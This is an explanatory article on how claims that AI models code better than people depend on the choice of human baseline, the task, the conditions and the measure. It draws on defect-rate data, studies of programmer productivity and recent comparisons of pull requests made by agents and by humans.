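# Comparing AI-written code with human developers' code: which humans should be the baseline?

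## What is being compared when a model is said to code better than people?

Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text on request, including a good deal of computer code. Researchers, employers and the companies that sell the models want to know how that code compares with the work of human developers. They compare the model's result with a baseline, which is the performance of some group of people on the same measure. The reference population is the wider group those people come from, such as all paid developers or everyone who applied for a certain job.

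Studies comparing AI-written code with human code often disagree. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (2026) describes one study in which GPT-4o's solutions to a set of programming problems had fewer bugs than human solutions. In another study it describes, on 72 software tasks, the human code followed coding standards more closely and GPT-4's code tended to be more complex. Both results can be right because the studies used different tasks, people and measures.

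### How code gets written, checked and shipped

Source code is the written instructions that make up a program, and a mistake in them is called a defect, or bug. Developers mostly change an existing code base, a collection of files that a team shares, and seldom write a whole program from scratch. A developer makes the changes in a separate copy, called a branch, and then asks the team to accept them. On GitHub, a website that hosts many software projects, this request is called a pull request. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request shows the changed lines, the discussion about them and the results of automatic checks. If the team accepts the request, someone merges it, which makes the changes part of the shared code. Projects usually have maintainers, who look after the code and decide what to merge.

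The automatic checks are mostly tests and static analysis. A test runs the program on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. For example, a test of a tax calculator might enter an income of 30,000 and check the tax due. Tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to look for. Static analysis inspects the code without running it and warns about patterns that often cause trouble, such as a password written into a file. Some of these warnings are false alarms.

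In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to the code. Google requires this for almost every change. The author sends the change to a reviewer, who comments on particular lines. The author then revises it, sometimes over several rounds, until the reviewer marks it "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the code base must also approve it. Reviewers look for bugs, but Google puts more weight on whether other engineers will understand the code later.

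### The four parts of a claim

To understand any claim that a model codes better than people, a reader needs to know which people it was compared with, on what tasks, under what conditions and by what measure. The conditions include how much time each side had, what tools it could use, whether anyone reviewed the work and how many attempts counted.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported that the model had "scored higher than any human candidate ever" on a take-home exam for job applicants, within a two-hour limit. Hume, who designed the exam, explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that the applicants were seeking jobs in performance engineering, the specialised work of making programs run faster. More than 1,000 people took some version of the exam, but the time limit was four hours until the second version reduced it to two. The task was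 to speed up one program on a simulated chip. The score was the number of clock cycles, or machine steps, that the program needed, so readability did not affect it.

Applicants could use AI tools, and the person with the best two-hour score had relied heavily on Claude 4, so the human record was set by a person working with an earlier model. According to a footnote in the announcement, Claude Opus 4.5 made several tries and the method selected among them. In one casual session the model reached 1,790 cycles, about level with the best human score in two hours. With repeated tries, it reached 1,579 in the same time. With no time limit, the fastest human solution was still well ahead of anything a Claude model had managed by January 2026. Whether the model matched, beat or trailed the best human therefore depended on the time limit and the number of tries.

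The result also depends on which people and tasks are chosen. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that a much later model, Claude Fable 5.1, "remains well below" its own researchers and engineers at AI research and development. This is consistent with the exam result, because the company's staff are a different group from its applicants and their work covers much more than one optimisation problem.

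### Which people, and which figure stands for them

Calling a baseline "expert" says little about how hard it is to beat. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, recruited 24 researchers with relevant experience and had at least two attempt each task with equal time and computing power. Its expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task, which is harder to beat than a typical expert's attempt because one person's poor result doesn't count if someone else does better. By contrast, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That may be sensible for general reasoning, but it would be a very low bar for programming, since most such adults do not program.

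The choice of population can reverse a result. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared pull requests for setting up servers and networks from people and from agents, which are models that carry out a task by themselves. Overall, projects merged changes from undisclosed agents 8.5 percentage points more often than human changes, but within the same project they merged them 4.0 points less often. The overall lead came from which projects received the agents' changes, so a maintainer who wants to compare agents with the project's own contributors needs the within-project figure.

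Once the population is chosen, the comparison needs a number to represent it. In a hypothetical example, five developers leave 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150 defects per thousand lines of code. The mean (the total divided by five) is 50, and the median (the middle value when they are ranked) is 30. A quintile is a fifth of the population, so each developer here is one quintile, and the weakest quintile is the developer who leaves 150. A model in the same example leaves 35.

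| Human baseline | Defects per thousand lines | Model at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Best developer | 10 | worse |
| Median | 30 | worse |
| Mean | 50 | better |
| Weakest fifth | 150 | better |

The model does better than the mean of the five developers but worse than the median. An advertisement could truthfully say that it makes 30% fewer errors than the average developer, although three of the five developers did better. This is because the weakest developer's 150 defects raise the mean. If that developer had left 60 defects, the mean would be 32 and the model would be worse than average, with no change in its own work.

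The average developer's defect rate can also differ from the rate for the team's code as a whole. Suppose the four stronger developers write 10,000 lines each and the weakest writes only 1,000. Together they leave 1,150 defects in 41,000 lines, or 28 per thousand. The model's rate of 35 per thousand is still better than the average developer's, but worse than the team's overall rate.

Real measurements are lopsided in the same way, with many low values and a few very high ones. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, therefore compares ranks instead of means, using a statistic called Cliff's delta. Across all pairings of a model result with a human result, delta is the share in which the model's figure is higher minus the share in which it is lower. In the invented case, three developers have fewer defects than the model and two have more, so delta is (3 − 2) / 5, or 0.2. The positive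 sign means the model tends to leave more defects, and the 150 counts no more than the 40.

### Giving both sides the same task

In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) argue for "species-fair" comparisons, a term from the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone, in which people and models get the same exercise, instructions and computing environment and are judged by the same measures. Earlier studies often did not meet this standard. In one study of more than 500,000 code samples, the researchers prompted the models with a description and an outline extracted from the finished human code, which is arguably a different task from the one the human had. The study of 72 tasks gave both sides the same prompt, but one person wrote all of its human code.

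Egli and Balebako's own pilot shows how easily a human baseline can be unrepresentative. For part of the pilot, they took about five high-ranking solutions per puzzle from a public programming contest. Every human program worked, while the models produced correct output in 2,615 of the 3,832 programs that the researchers ran. Egli and Balebako attribute the perfect human score to picking top-rated code, and they don't claim that developers in general would match it. They also found that the exercise predicted correctness better than the model did, so a study with different puzzles could easily have ranked the same models and people differently.

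The number of attempts matters just as much. Coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Comparing that 83% with a developer's first submission would give the model an unfair advantage. It would also overstate what a user gets, because somebody still has to recognise a correct program among the five. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, Kadam (2026) notes that the gains from repeated attempts level off when there is no reliable way to pick the right one.

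Published reports often omit these details. The best count, from a neighbouring field, is in *HumanVQA* (2026), which examined 101 reports on tests in which models answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, covers the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and the test conditions. Coding studies could report the same details, since none are specific to chemistry or biology.

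### What counts as better code

Code quality has several parts, and a model can do better than people on one and worse on another. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), divides software product quality into nine characteristics. Kadam narrows these to four that suit source code: correctness, security, maintainability and efficiency.

Correct code gives accurate results. Researchers usually check this with tests, but incorrect programs can pass weak tests. Kadam reports that when the EvalPlus project expanded the tests of one popular benchmark 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9% and the ranking of the models changed. Efficient code does its job within set limits of time, memory and other resources.

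arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a summary of the standard, defines security as the degree to which a product protects information so that people and other systems get only the access they should have. Researchers measure it either by running static analysis or by attacking the program to see whether the attack works. Static-analysis tools disagree a good deal, so a count of warnings means little without the name of the tool. On the same model-written code, Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of programs, while CodeQL flagged between 9.1% and 17%.

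Maintainability is how easily the people responsible for a program can change it. It is the hardest of the four to measure, and studies mostly use proxies such as the number of paths through the code. In *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025), practitioners treated correctness as a precondition and put maintainability first among the remaining qualities.

A high score on one part does not guarantee high scores on the others. Kadam cites a benchmark of realistic programming requests on which 57% of one agent's solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) applied static analysis to 65,663 programs from 73 models and found differences, especially in maintainability, that the models' test scores did not capture. A study that reports only the share of tests passed measures correctness but not the other three parts.

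### First drafts, reviewed code and shipped products

The comparison also depends on when defects are counted. Injected defects are all those a writer makes, and delivered defects are those still present when the software ships. Suppose the median developer from the earlier example injects 30 defects per thousand lines, the model injects 35, and review and testing remove 80% of both. The developer's first draft then has 30 defects per thousand lines to the model's 35, and the shipped code has 6 to the model's 7, so the developer does slightly better at either stage. But comparing the model's first draft with the developer's reviewed code gives 35 against 6, which makes the model look nearly six times as bad. Review and testing also may not remove the same share of defects from both, because the developer and the model may make different kinds of mistakes.

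This lopsided comparison is common. Efficiency benchmarks, for instance, compare a model's first attempt with a human reference solution known to be fast. Kadam reports that on one such benchmark, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the reference solutions. This result is useful for judging how much a model could improve, but not for determining whether GPT-4 wrote slower code than an ordinary developer would have on a first attempt.

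Kraishan's study comes much closer to comparing shipped code with shipped code. It followed merged pull requests for 90 days and counted how often projects reverted, or undid, the changes. Projects reverted 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of changes by Devin, another coding agent. The data end in July 2025, so they cover early versions of both products. They also cover only merged changes, and people chose which jobs to give each agent.

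*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects, shows how much that filtering hides. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Of those approved, projects merged 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's. A study that began with approved changes would therefore have missed the 18-point gap in approval.

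"Reviewed" also means something different for human and agent code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which again compared changes within the same projects, found that 25% of reviewed human pull requests were reviewed only by people, compared with 8% of agents'. AI tools alone accounted for more than half of the recorded reviews in each group, so a merged change may have no recorded human review, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

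## How many errors do human developers make?

In one long-running training course, professional developers made about 120 defects per thousand lines of code, or roughly one in every eight lines. Developers, their tools and their testers remove most defects before software ships. Estimates for finished software are mostly between one and ten per thousand lines.

### The Personal Software Process data

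The figure of 120 comes from the Personal Software Process, or PSP, a method and training course from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Developers on the course write a series of small programs. They log every defect they find and the stages at which they made and removed it. Humphrey, who led the work on PSP, gives results in *The Watts New?* (2009) for 810 industrial developers who wrote more than 8,000 programs.

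| Group of developers | Average defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|
| All 810 | 120.8 |
| Best quarter | 61.9 |
| Best tenth | 28.9 |
| Best hundredth | 11.2 |

Developers overall averaged 120.8 defects per thousand lines, about twice the average for the best quarter and nearly eleven times that for the best 1%. The table doesn't give a median or a figure for the weakest fifth. If every developer counts equally, those outside the best quarter must have averaged about 140 defects per thousand lines.

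*Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2020) describes the course, using records of 1,356 developers from 1995 to 2006. Nearly all the classes took place in industry, and early adopters included Boeing, Honeywell and Microsoft. The developers completed ten exercises, mostly statistical programs of 100 to 200 lines that took an afternoon each. They used their own computers and the programming language they knew best. The instructors supplied the formulas, the required tests and worked examples, and they checked each developer's records before accepting an exercise. They also told developers not to use library procedures (ready-made pieces of code), because the exercises had to produce a measurable number of lines and defects.

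The top 1% of 810 developers is only about eight people. Each wrote perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 lines over the ten exercises, so a rate of 11.2 defects per 1,000 lines means about 11 to 22 logged defects per person. Some of the eight may have been lucky, and a developer who forgot to log mistakes would also have scored well.

Ganssle explains in *Are You a Superprogrammer?* that the course counted as a defect anything in the code that someone had to correct, even a wrong comment (a note that programmers leave for each other). Many defects were typing mistakes. Nichols, Tasistro and colleagues (2012) report in *TSP Symposium 2012 Proceedings* that about 40% of the defects developers made while coding were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which break the grammar of the programming language. The compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, rejects most of these at once.

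Compilers miss some slips. In C, a single equals sign stores a value and a double one compares two values, so a developer who types one instead of two may get a program that runs but does the wrong thing. Humphrey found that the compiler missed 9.4% of the syntax slips in his own C++ programs.

The 120 includes slips that lasted only until the developer compiled the program, so it is a poor match for the errors in a model's finished answer. An agent that compiles and repairs its code before handing it over has already removed some of its own mistakes, and nobody has counted them. The defects left in the code that a developer hands over for testing would be a closer match, and there are far fewer of them than the developer made along the way.

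### How working methods change the results

The PSP course also gives some evidence of how much a developer's results depend on working methods. Developers start the course working roughly as they usually do. Later exercises add more careful design, as well as reviews in which developers read through their own design and code before compiling.

In the doctoral dissertation *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, Paulk (2005) sorted developers into quarters by how many defects testing found in their first three programs, then compared each group's first exercise with its tenth. The larger of the two data sets covers classes from 1994 to 2001, and the comparison includes only people who finished all ten exercises.

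| Group | Defects found in testing per thousand lines, first exercise | Tenth exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Best quarter (144 developers) | 13.8 | 6.6 |
| Weakest quarter (134 developers) | 78.5 | 15.6 |

By the end of the course, the best quarter's figure had fallen by about half and the weakest quarter's by about four fifths, almost to where the best quarter started. The gap between them shrank from nearly sixfold to just over twofold. In a smaller set of records from 298 developers, it shrank less, from 6.6-fold to 4.9-fold. With extreme values removed, Paulk puts the improvement at more than twofold for the best quarter and more than fourfold for the weakest.

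Part of the weakest quarter's improvement was probably chance. Some developers land in the bottom group because they had a bad day on an early exercise, and they would do better later without any training. The same effect should make the best quarter look worse over time, so the halving of their figure is stronger evidence of real improvement. But the course had no comparison group that kept using old methods for all ten exercises, so practice may account for some of the gain.

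Paulk's figures count only the defects that testing found, so the developers may also have made just as many mistakes but caught more of them before testing. Among C programmers in the larger data set, reviews at the recommended pace of below 200 lines an hour removed about 52% of the defects present, compared with 42% for faster reviews.

There is some evidence that developers also made fewer mistakes. An article in the magazine Dr. Dobb's gives totals for 3,240 programs that 810 developers wrote with the more advanced versions of PSP. They introduced 28,598 defects in design and coding, or about nine per program. The article doesn't give the length of the programs, so the defect rate can only be estimated roughly. If they had the usual 100 to 200 lines, the rate was between 44 and 88 per thousand lines, well below the 120.8 for the whole course.

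Paulk found that years of programming experience had no significant effect on defects in testing, and Shrikanth and colleagues also found that more experienced developers did not produce fewer defects. An employer who wants a demanding baseline therefore can't just choose people with long careers, and also needs to say how those people worked. A model that beats a company's weakest developers today might not beat the same people after they start reviewing their code properly.

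### From first draft to finished product

Dr. Dobb's also includes an example from Humphrey of how many defects remain at each stage of development. A 50,000-line product with a typical 100 defects per thousand lines starts with about 5,000 defects. Compiling removes about half, so about 2,500 are left when testing starts. Unit tests, which check small parts of the program separately, find about half of those. The remaining 1,250, or 25 per thousand lines, go into system testing, where testers run the parts together.

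Defects found late take by far the most time. Developers find two or three defects an hour in unit testing, but each defect in system testing takes 10 to 20 hours to find and fix. At that rate, the last 1,250 defects would take 12,500 to 25,000 hours, or 15 to 30 months for a team of five who each work 2,000 hours a year.

The shares in Humphrey's example are averages, and they vary with the methods developers use. Nichols and colleagues studied exercises in which developers followed the full PSP method and found that nearly a quarter of all defects still reached unit testing, about half the share in Humphrey's example. Removing a defect at that stage took seven times as much effort as removing it earlier.

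Many defects in real projects survive even long testing. Humphrey cites an internal report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, on three software systems of about 20,000 lines each. The programmers had already compiled the code and run unit and integration tests. System testing then lasted two years or more and found between 6.5 and nearly 9 further defects per thousand lines. Testers were still finding new defects near the end, so some probably remained.

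Humphrey uses figures from the researcher Capers Jones for defects in delivered software. The figures are grouped by the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how well an organisation defines and manages its development process. Organisations at the lowest level delivered about 7.5 defects per thousand lines, and those at the highest delivered about 1. In *Latent Defects*, Ganssle uses later data from Jones to estimate about 2.5 defects per thousand lines for embedded software, which runs inside devices such as medical pumps. Developers of embedded software remove about 95% of defects before delivery.

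| Stage | Defects per thousand lines | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Made during the PSP course | about 120 | Humphrey |
| Left at the start of testing | about 50 | Dr. Dobb's |
| Left after unit testing | about 25 | Dr. Dobb's |
| Found in system testing of spacecraft software | 6.5 to 9 | Humphrey |
| Left in delivered embedded software | about 2.5 | Ganssle |
| Left in delivered software, by maturity level | 1 to 7.5 | Humphrey |

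These rows describe different projects, so the table doesn't track one body of code from first draft to release. Still, comparing a first draft with shipped code could be misleading, since the rate on the PSP course is 16 to 120 times the delivered rates.

### Why the estimates disagree

Not all of the best-known estimates of human error rates fit this pattern. Horner and Symons (2019), in *Understanding Error Rates in Software Engineering*, put the average at 10 to 20 observable errors per thousand lines. They say that even software tested as thoroughly as practicable has about 10 per thousand. That is higher than the rate in delivered software from even the least organised companies in Humphrey's data.

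Horner and Symons looked at about 100 papers in a leading software engineering journal whose summaries mentioned software errors. They kept the 11 that covered at least five projects, many types of error and several kinds of application. One of the two researchers also ran a static-analysis tool on part of the Linux operating system. The result is a rough average, because the papers used very different categories and the researchers already expected a rate of a few errors per hundred lines before they began.

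Some of the disagreement probably comes from what counts as an error. Horner and Symons count any failure to meet the specification, which states what the software is supposed to do. The error the studies reported most often was misunderstanding the specification. A developer who misreads a requirement may write tests based on the same misreading, and the program will then pass them. PSP developers had little chance to make this kind of mistake because each exercise came with the formulas and examples. They logged many typing slips instead, which would hardly ever appear in a study of finished software.

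The unit of measurement varies too. Horner and Symons count each statement, or complete instruction, as a line of code. PSP counts new and changed lines. Ganssle converted Capers Jones's figures from function points, a measure of what a program does for its users, into lines of C. Two studies of the same product could report different error rates just because they measured its size differently.

The difference between exercises and ordinary work may be more serious. Rod (2021), a former PSP instructor writing on a mailing list about system safety, doubted the data's significance because they came from individuals writing fairly small programs. Such data can't show the effects of scale or teamwork. In a large project, one developer's change can break another's code, and nobody may understand the whole system. But teams also have reviewers and testers who catch mistakes an individual would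 miss.

*The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes records from 45 projects that real teams ran between 2010 and 2017, including five safety-critical ones. The teams logged 35,367 defects during development. But the paper analyses how long tasks took and not the defect data, so it gives no defect rate to compare with Humphrey's.

Paulk notes that developers who choose a course like this could also differ from the profession as a whole. The exercises are at least twenty years old. Editors now mark many syntax errors as the developer types, and developers use ready-made libraries for jobs that people on the course had to write themselves. Developers today could average well below 120 defects, but none of these sources reports a measurement from a comparable group.

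### Looking harder finds more defects

All these figures also leave out any defects that nobody found. Derek Jones (2021), in *Analysis of some Work Breakdown Structure projects*, argues that Humphrey's table should say "detected defects" and that the numbers mean little unless we know how much effort went into detection. Jones points out that a program will have zero known defects if nobody looks for them.

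Jones was replying to Martyn Thomas, who had mentioned a case from a House of Commons report. In 1993 a contractor reviewed the Chinook helicopter's engine-control software and stopped after examining 18% of the code, having found 486 anomalies. If the rest of the code was similar, a full review would have found about 2,700.

The number of errors found depends on how people search as well as how much. Humphrey describes a program that had supported a website for more than two years before a security audit found one functional defect and 16 security defects. Users had little reason to notice the security defects, because the site did what they wanted.

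Users also find defects by using a product, so a larger share of the defects in popular software gets found. Ganssle estimates that in a product of 100,000 lines, about 12% of the defects left at delivery will show up in the first year if it has one user, and about 90% if it has ten million. A new program with few users can therefore have many defects even if few are known.

The events of 2026 show this on a much larger scale. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft fixed more vulnerabilities, or defects that an attacker can exploit, than in all of 2020, its previous record year, when it fixed 1,261. Microsoft credits large language models with finding so many. In November it fixed another 1,093, which brought the year's total to more than 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier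 the company had averaged about 100 a month.

Other software shows the same trend. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that vulnerability disclosures across the industry rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck says researchers found most of these vulnerabilities with the help of AI.

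Some of the increase could come from faulty new code, including code that AI tools wrote. But much of Windows is many years old and can't have become ten times as defective in a year. One of the flaws Microsoft fixed in October affected Windows 10, which it had originally planned to stop updating a year earlier. Better searching is the more likely explanation for most of the rise, and it means that earlier counts of human-made defects in the same software were far too low.

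Searching one set of code for errors more thoroughly than the other can distort a comparison in either direction. Suppose a company scans a model's new code with the best tools of 2026 and compares the result with a human defect rate from 2004. The model will look worse than it should, because nobody searched the human code as carefully. If the company instead compares bug reports from a new AI-written product with those from an old, popular human-written one, the model will look better than it should, because far more people have had time to find the human mistakes. To avoid both problems, researchers need to search both sets of code with the same tools for the same length of time.

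### Ordinary teams and a very careful one

Teams may differ even more than individuals in how many defects reach their users. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu compares ordinary software companies with Centaur, a small processor designer where Luu worked until 2013. By Luu's account, Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu estimates that a typical company that relies on code review ships "maybe a thousand times" as many bugs per person.

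Centaur did not review code by default, and its engineers wrote almost no tests by hand. It employed about 20 test engineers alongside 20 designers, and about 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock. Most of the machines generated new tests by varying the inputs at random, a method called fuzzing. When a test exposed a bug, the company kept the test permanently. The full collection eventually took three months to run.

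The thousandfold figure is Luu's own impression, and the essay gives no bug counts for other companies, but it seems at least possible. One bug a year among about 40 engineers is 0.025 per engineer, and a thousand times that is 25 per engineer per year, or about one every two weeks. Centaur's actual rate was below one bug a year, so the implied rate for a typical company would be lower too.

Comparing a processor company with software companies also raises some doubts. A chip with a serious fault is expensive to replace, so Centaur had a strong reason to test heavily, while a company that runs a website can often fix a mistake within hours. The two kinds of company may also have different standards for what counts as a significant bug. Luu replies that the same testing methods have worked on every kind of software where people said they would fail. Luu also argues that testing took less effort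 away from development than people assume, because Centaur spent roughly 55% of its effort on testing and could have put only about 2.2 times as much into development with no testing.

If Luu's estimate is even roughly right, claims about finished software depend heavily on which team is the baseline. A model with good tests could ship a tenth as many bugs per engineer as a typical company and still ship a hundred times as many as Centaur did.

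## Who is the average developer, and where do percentile claims place models?

Nobody keeps a full list of the people who write code, so researchers can't draw a random sample of them and measure the average. Programming contests and hiring tests rank large groups of people, and AI companies often report where a model would place among them. But contest entrants and job applicants can differ a good deal from developers in general.

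### Why there is no list to sample from

Researchers who want to describe a population usually pick names at random from a sampling frame, which is a list of the population's members. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (Baltes and Ralph, 2020) gives the example of a study of a city's households that takes 100 random numbers from the phone book. There is no such list of software developers because, unlike doctors in most countries, they don't need a license and so don't appear on a register.

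Unless a company gives them a list of its staff, researchers usually can't sample developers at random, according to *Worse Than Spam* (2017). *Lessons Learnt in Conducting Survey Research* (2017) calls the available sources "a universe of imperfect alternatives" and adds that census data on software professionals are uncommon. Without a census, researchers also have trouble checking whether the developers they found resemble the rest.

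Most studies therefore use whoever is easy to reach, which statisticians call convenience sampling. Baltes and Ralph reviewed recent, high-quality software engineering research and found that random sampling was rare. They also warn about studies that sample at random only after excluding most of the population. For example, a random sample of 50 English-language open-source projects on GitHub would represent projects of that kind, not software in general. They don't think every study needs a random sample, and a carefully chosen group can still resemble the population in the ways that matter. But a claim about the average developer requires knowing what the population looks like.

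The average also depends on who counts as a developer. The word could cover only people who write software for a living, or it could also include people who write open-source software (many of whom are paid developers too), students, and scientists or accountants who occasionally write a short program. The following invented example compares the same model with three of these groups on the same test.

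| Group | People | Share the model beats |
|---|---|---|
| Paid developers | 1,000 | 30% |
| Students | 1,000 | 70% |
| Occasional programmers | 8,000 | 95% |

The model beats 300 paid developers, 700 students and 7,600 occasional programmers, or 86% of all 10,000 people. It is well above the median for everyone who writes code but well below the median for paid developers.

Researchers can also change the population by accident when they drop people who fail. Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* analyses data on 100 professionals from two Eastern European outsourcing companies who attempted five Java tasks. On the easiest task, 96 produced an acceptable solution, and on the hardest only 15 did. A model that solved the hardest task would have done better than 85 of the professionals. But if researchers compared its speed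 only with that of people who also solved the task, the baseline would be the best 15.

### How widely developers differ

The best-known figure for differences between programmers comes from a 1968 experiment designed to compare two ways of debugging. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, Sackman, Erikson and Grant tested whether programmers debug faster at an interactive terminal or when they submit a program and wait two hours for the results. Their 12 programmers had an average of seven years' experience. Each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. They debugged one at the terminal and the other under the two-hour delay, until each program handled a standard set of inputs without errors.

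The terminal was faster, but times varied much more between people than between the two methods. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. For the maze program, the ratio was 26 to 1. The ratios for writing the programs were 16 to 1 for algebra and 25 to 1 for the maze.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, shows that the figure of 28 compares people at the terminal with people who had to wait, and whose recorded hours included the waiting. Within one condition, the largest ratio is 14 to 1. It drops to 9.5 to 1 without the three of the 12 who wrote in assembly language, a low-level language that is slower to work in. Dickey, in *Programmer variability*, adds that only eight of the 12 already knew the recommended language and that one group had 4.6 times as much experience with the interactive system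 as the other.

Some writers still defend the tenfold difference. Construx's *Origins of 10X* accepts that the experiment had flaws but argues that the data show a very large gap even after correction. Prechelt agrees that the corrected figures still support a roughly tenfold difference between the extremes.

Prechelt's more important objection is to comparing the slowest person with the fastest. The ratio between their times tends to grow as more people take part, because a larger group is more likely to include someone even slower. Prechelt instead splits each group into a faster and a slower half and compares their medians. Across 61 tasks and 614 people, most of them computer science students, the slower half usually took at most about twice as long as the faster half, although the gap was larger for programming than for tasks such as reviewing code. Many participants saved time by handing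 in worse work, so completion time doesn't fully measure how well they did.

Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) uses the times of programmers who solved the same problem in Java to show how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Comparison of working times | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Longest to shortest | 17 |
| 90th percentile to median | 3.7 |
| 75th percentile to 25th | 2.55 |

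Third Bit concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. But its figures are working times, so a programmer at the 90th percentile is slow. The ratio of 3.7 therefore compares slow programmers, rather than good ones, with the median.

Larger studies of professionals give similar results. In the 1980s the consultants Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister ran "coding war games", in which developers from different companies did the same programming task in their own offices. Prechelt reports that in the 1984 games, with 166 developers from 35 organisations, the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half. A Learning Day's *On Coding War Games and Private Workspaces* (2013) reports that among 600 developers from 92 companies, the best outperformed the worst by 10 to 1 and the median by 2.5 to 1. These ratios imply that the median developer outperformed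 the worst by 4 to 1, so the median was closer in ratio to the best than to the worst.

Developers from the same company also performed at about the same level, even if they had never spoken to each other. Good working conditions could explain this, or companies may hire people of similar ability. Either way, a hundred developers from one employer provide much less information about the profession than one from each of a hundred employers, so a study that recruits its human baseline from one company may mostly measure that company.

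Differences between programmers could be larger in ordinary work than in experiments. Jørgensen cites a study of almost 200 programmers who worked on one application at one company over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, or about ten times as many per person as everyone else. But some of the programmers worked on the application only part of the time, so the figure doesn't show that the top quarter worked ten times as fast.

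### The same person on a different day

A single test also can't distinguish a weak developer from a good one having a bad day. William Nichols, a researcher at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), tried to separate the two using records from the Personal Software Process course. SEI's *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) describes his analysis of 494 people who wrote in C and finished all ten exercises. Because everyone did the same exercises, Nichols could rank them by speed on each one and follow each person's rank through the course.

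On a single exercise, the slowest person took up to 55 times as long as the fastest, but the middle half of the group took between 0.6 and 1.25 times the average, a ratio of about two. People's ranks also changed greatly between exercises. On average, a person's best and worst ranks over the ten exercises were 249 places apart, or half the field, and 482 of the 494 people beat the average time at least once. Even after ten exercises, Nichols could say with confidence only that the top 5% belonged in the top 20%.

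Nichols attributes about half of the variation in effort to differences in the same person's effort from task to task. Jørgensen analysed the same records with a different statistical model and got 37%. Jørgensen also found 36% among 20 experienced Norwegian developers who each did five tasks. Jørgensen's figure for the same records may be lower because the analysis used the logarithm of productivity, which gives less weight to extreme results.

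A single test exaggerates how much developers differ in lasting ability, because some of the variation in results is due to chance. On a typical exercise in the SEI data, a developer at the 80th percentile was about 2.7 times as productive as one at the 20th. If the chance variation is removed using Jørgensen's estimates, and the remainder follows the lognormal curve that fitted most of these exercises, the ratio falls to roughly 2.2.

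The weakest fifth of developers on one exercise includes some ordinary developers who had a bad day, as Paulk's weakest quarter did. A model that beats this group has therefore beaten an easier target than the developers who are weakest over the long run. To find those developers, a study needs several tasks per person, but most comparisons with models give each person only one or two.

Nichols finds that a few very slow performances account for most of the range, while Jørgensen finds a long tail of very productive people, partly in the same data. They can both be right because Nichols counts hours per task and Jørgensen counts tasks per hour. For example, if three developers take 2, 4 and 8 hours to do the same task, the slowest is furthest from the middle one. But if we count how many such tasks each could complete in an eight-hour day, we get 4, 2 and 1, and the fastest is furthest from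 the middle one.

Whether a model is better than average can depend on whether we measure hours per job or jobs per day. A model that takes 4.5 hours per job is faster than the developers' mean of 4.67 hours, but it completes only 1.8 jobs a day, below their mean of 2.3. The median avoids this contradiction because the middle developer takes 4 hours per job and completes two jobs a day, which is better than the model on both measures.

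### Can anyone measure developer performance?

Derek Jones, who studies data on software engineering, argues in The Shape of Code's *Comparing developer/LLM coding performance* that there is no effective measure of developer performance, so claims that models will soon outperform developers are "meaningless". Jones also expects managers to replace developers once a model is good enough and cheaper, whether or not it is technically better.

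Studies of individual differences between developers have used different measures of performance. According to Communications of the ACM, Laurent Bossavit, a critic of the tenfold claim, found that one study measured the time taken to finish and another the number of lines written. A developer who solves a problem in 50 clear lines could look better on time than a colleague who needs 500, but worse on lines written. There is no agreed way to combine speed, correctness, readability and help given to colleagues into one score, so "better than the median developer" has no definite meaning.

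The objection is weaker against narrow claims. Jørgensen gave developers the same task, required work of acceptable quality, and defined productivity as one divided by the effort, which makes it possible to say who was faster and by how much. There is also no need to agree on how to weight speed, errors and clarity if a model does better than most people on all three across a broad set of tasks, because it would be better under any sensible weighting.

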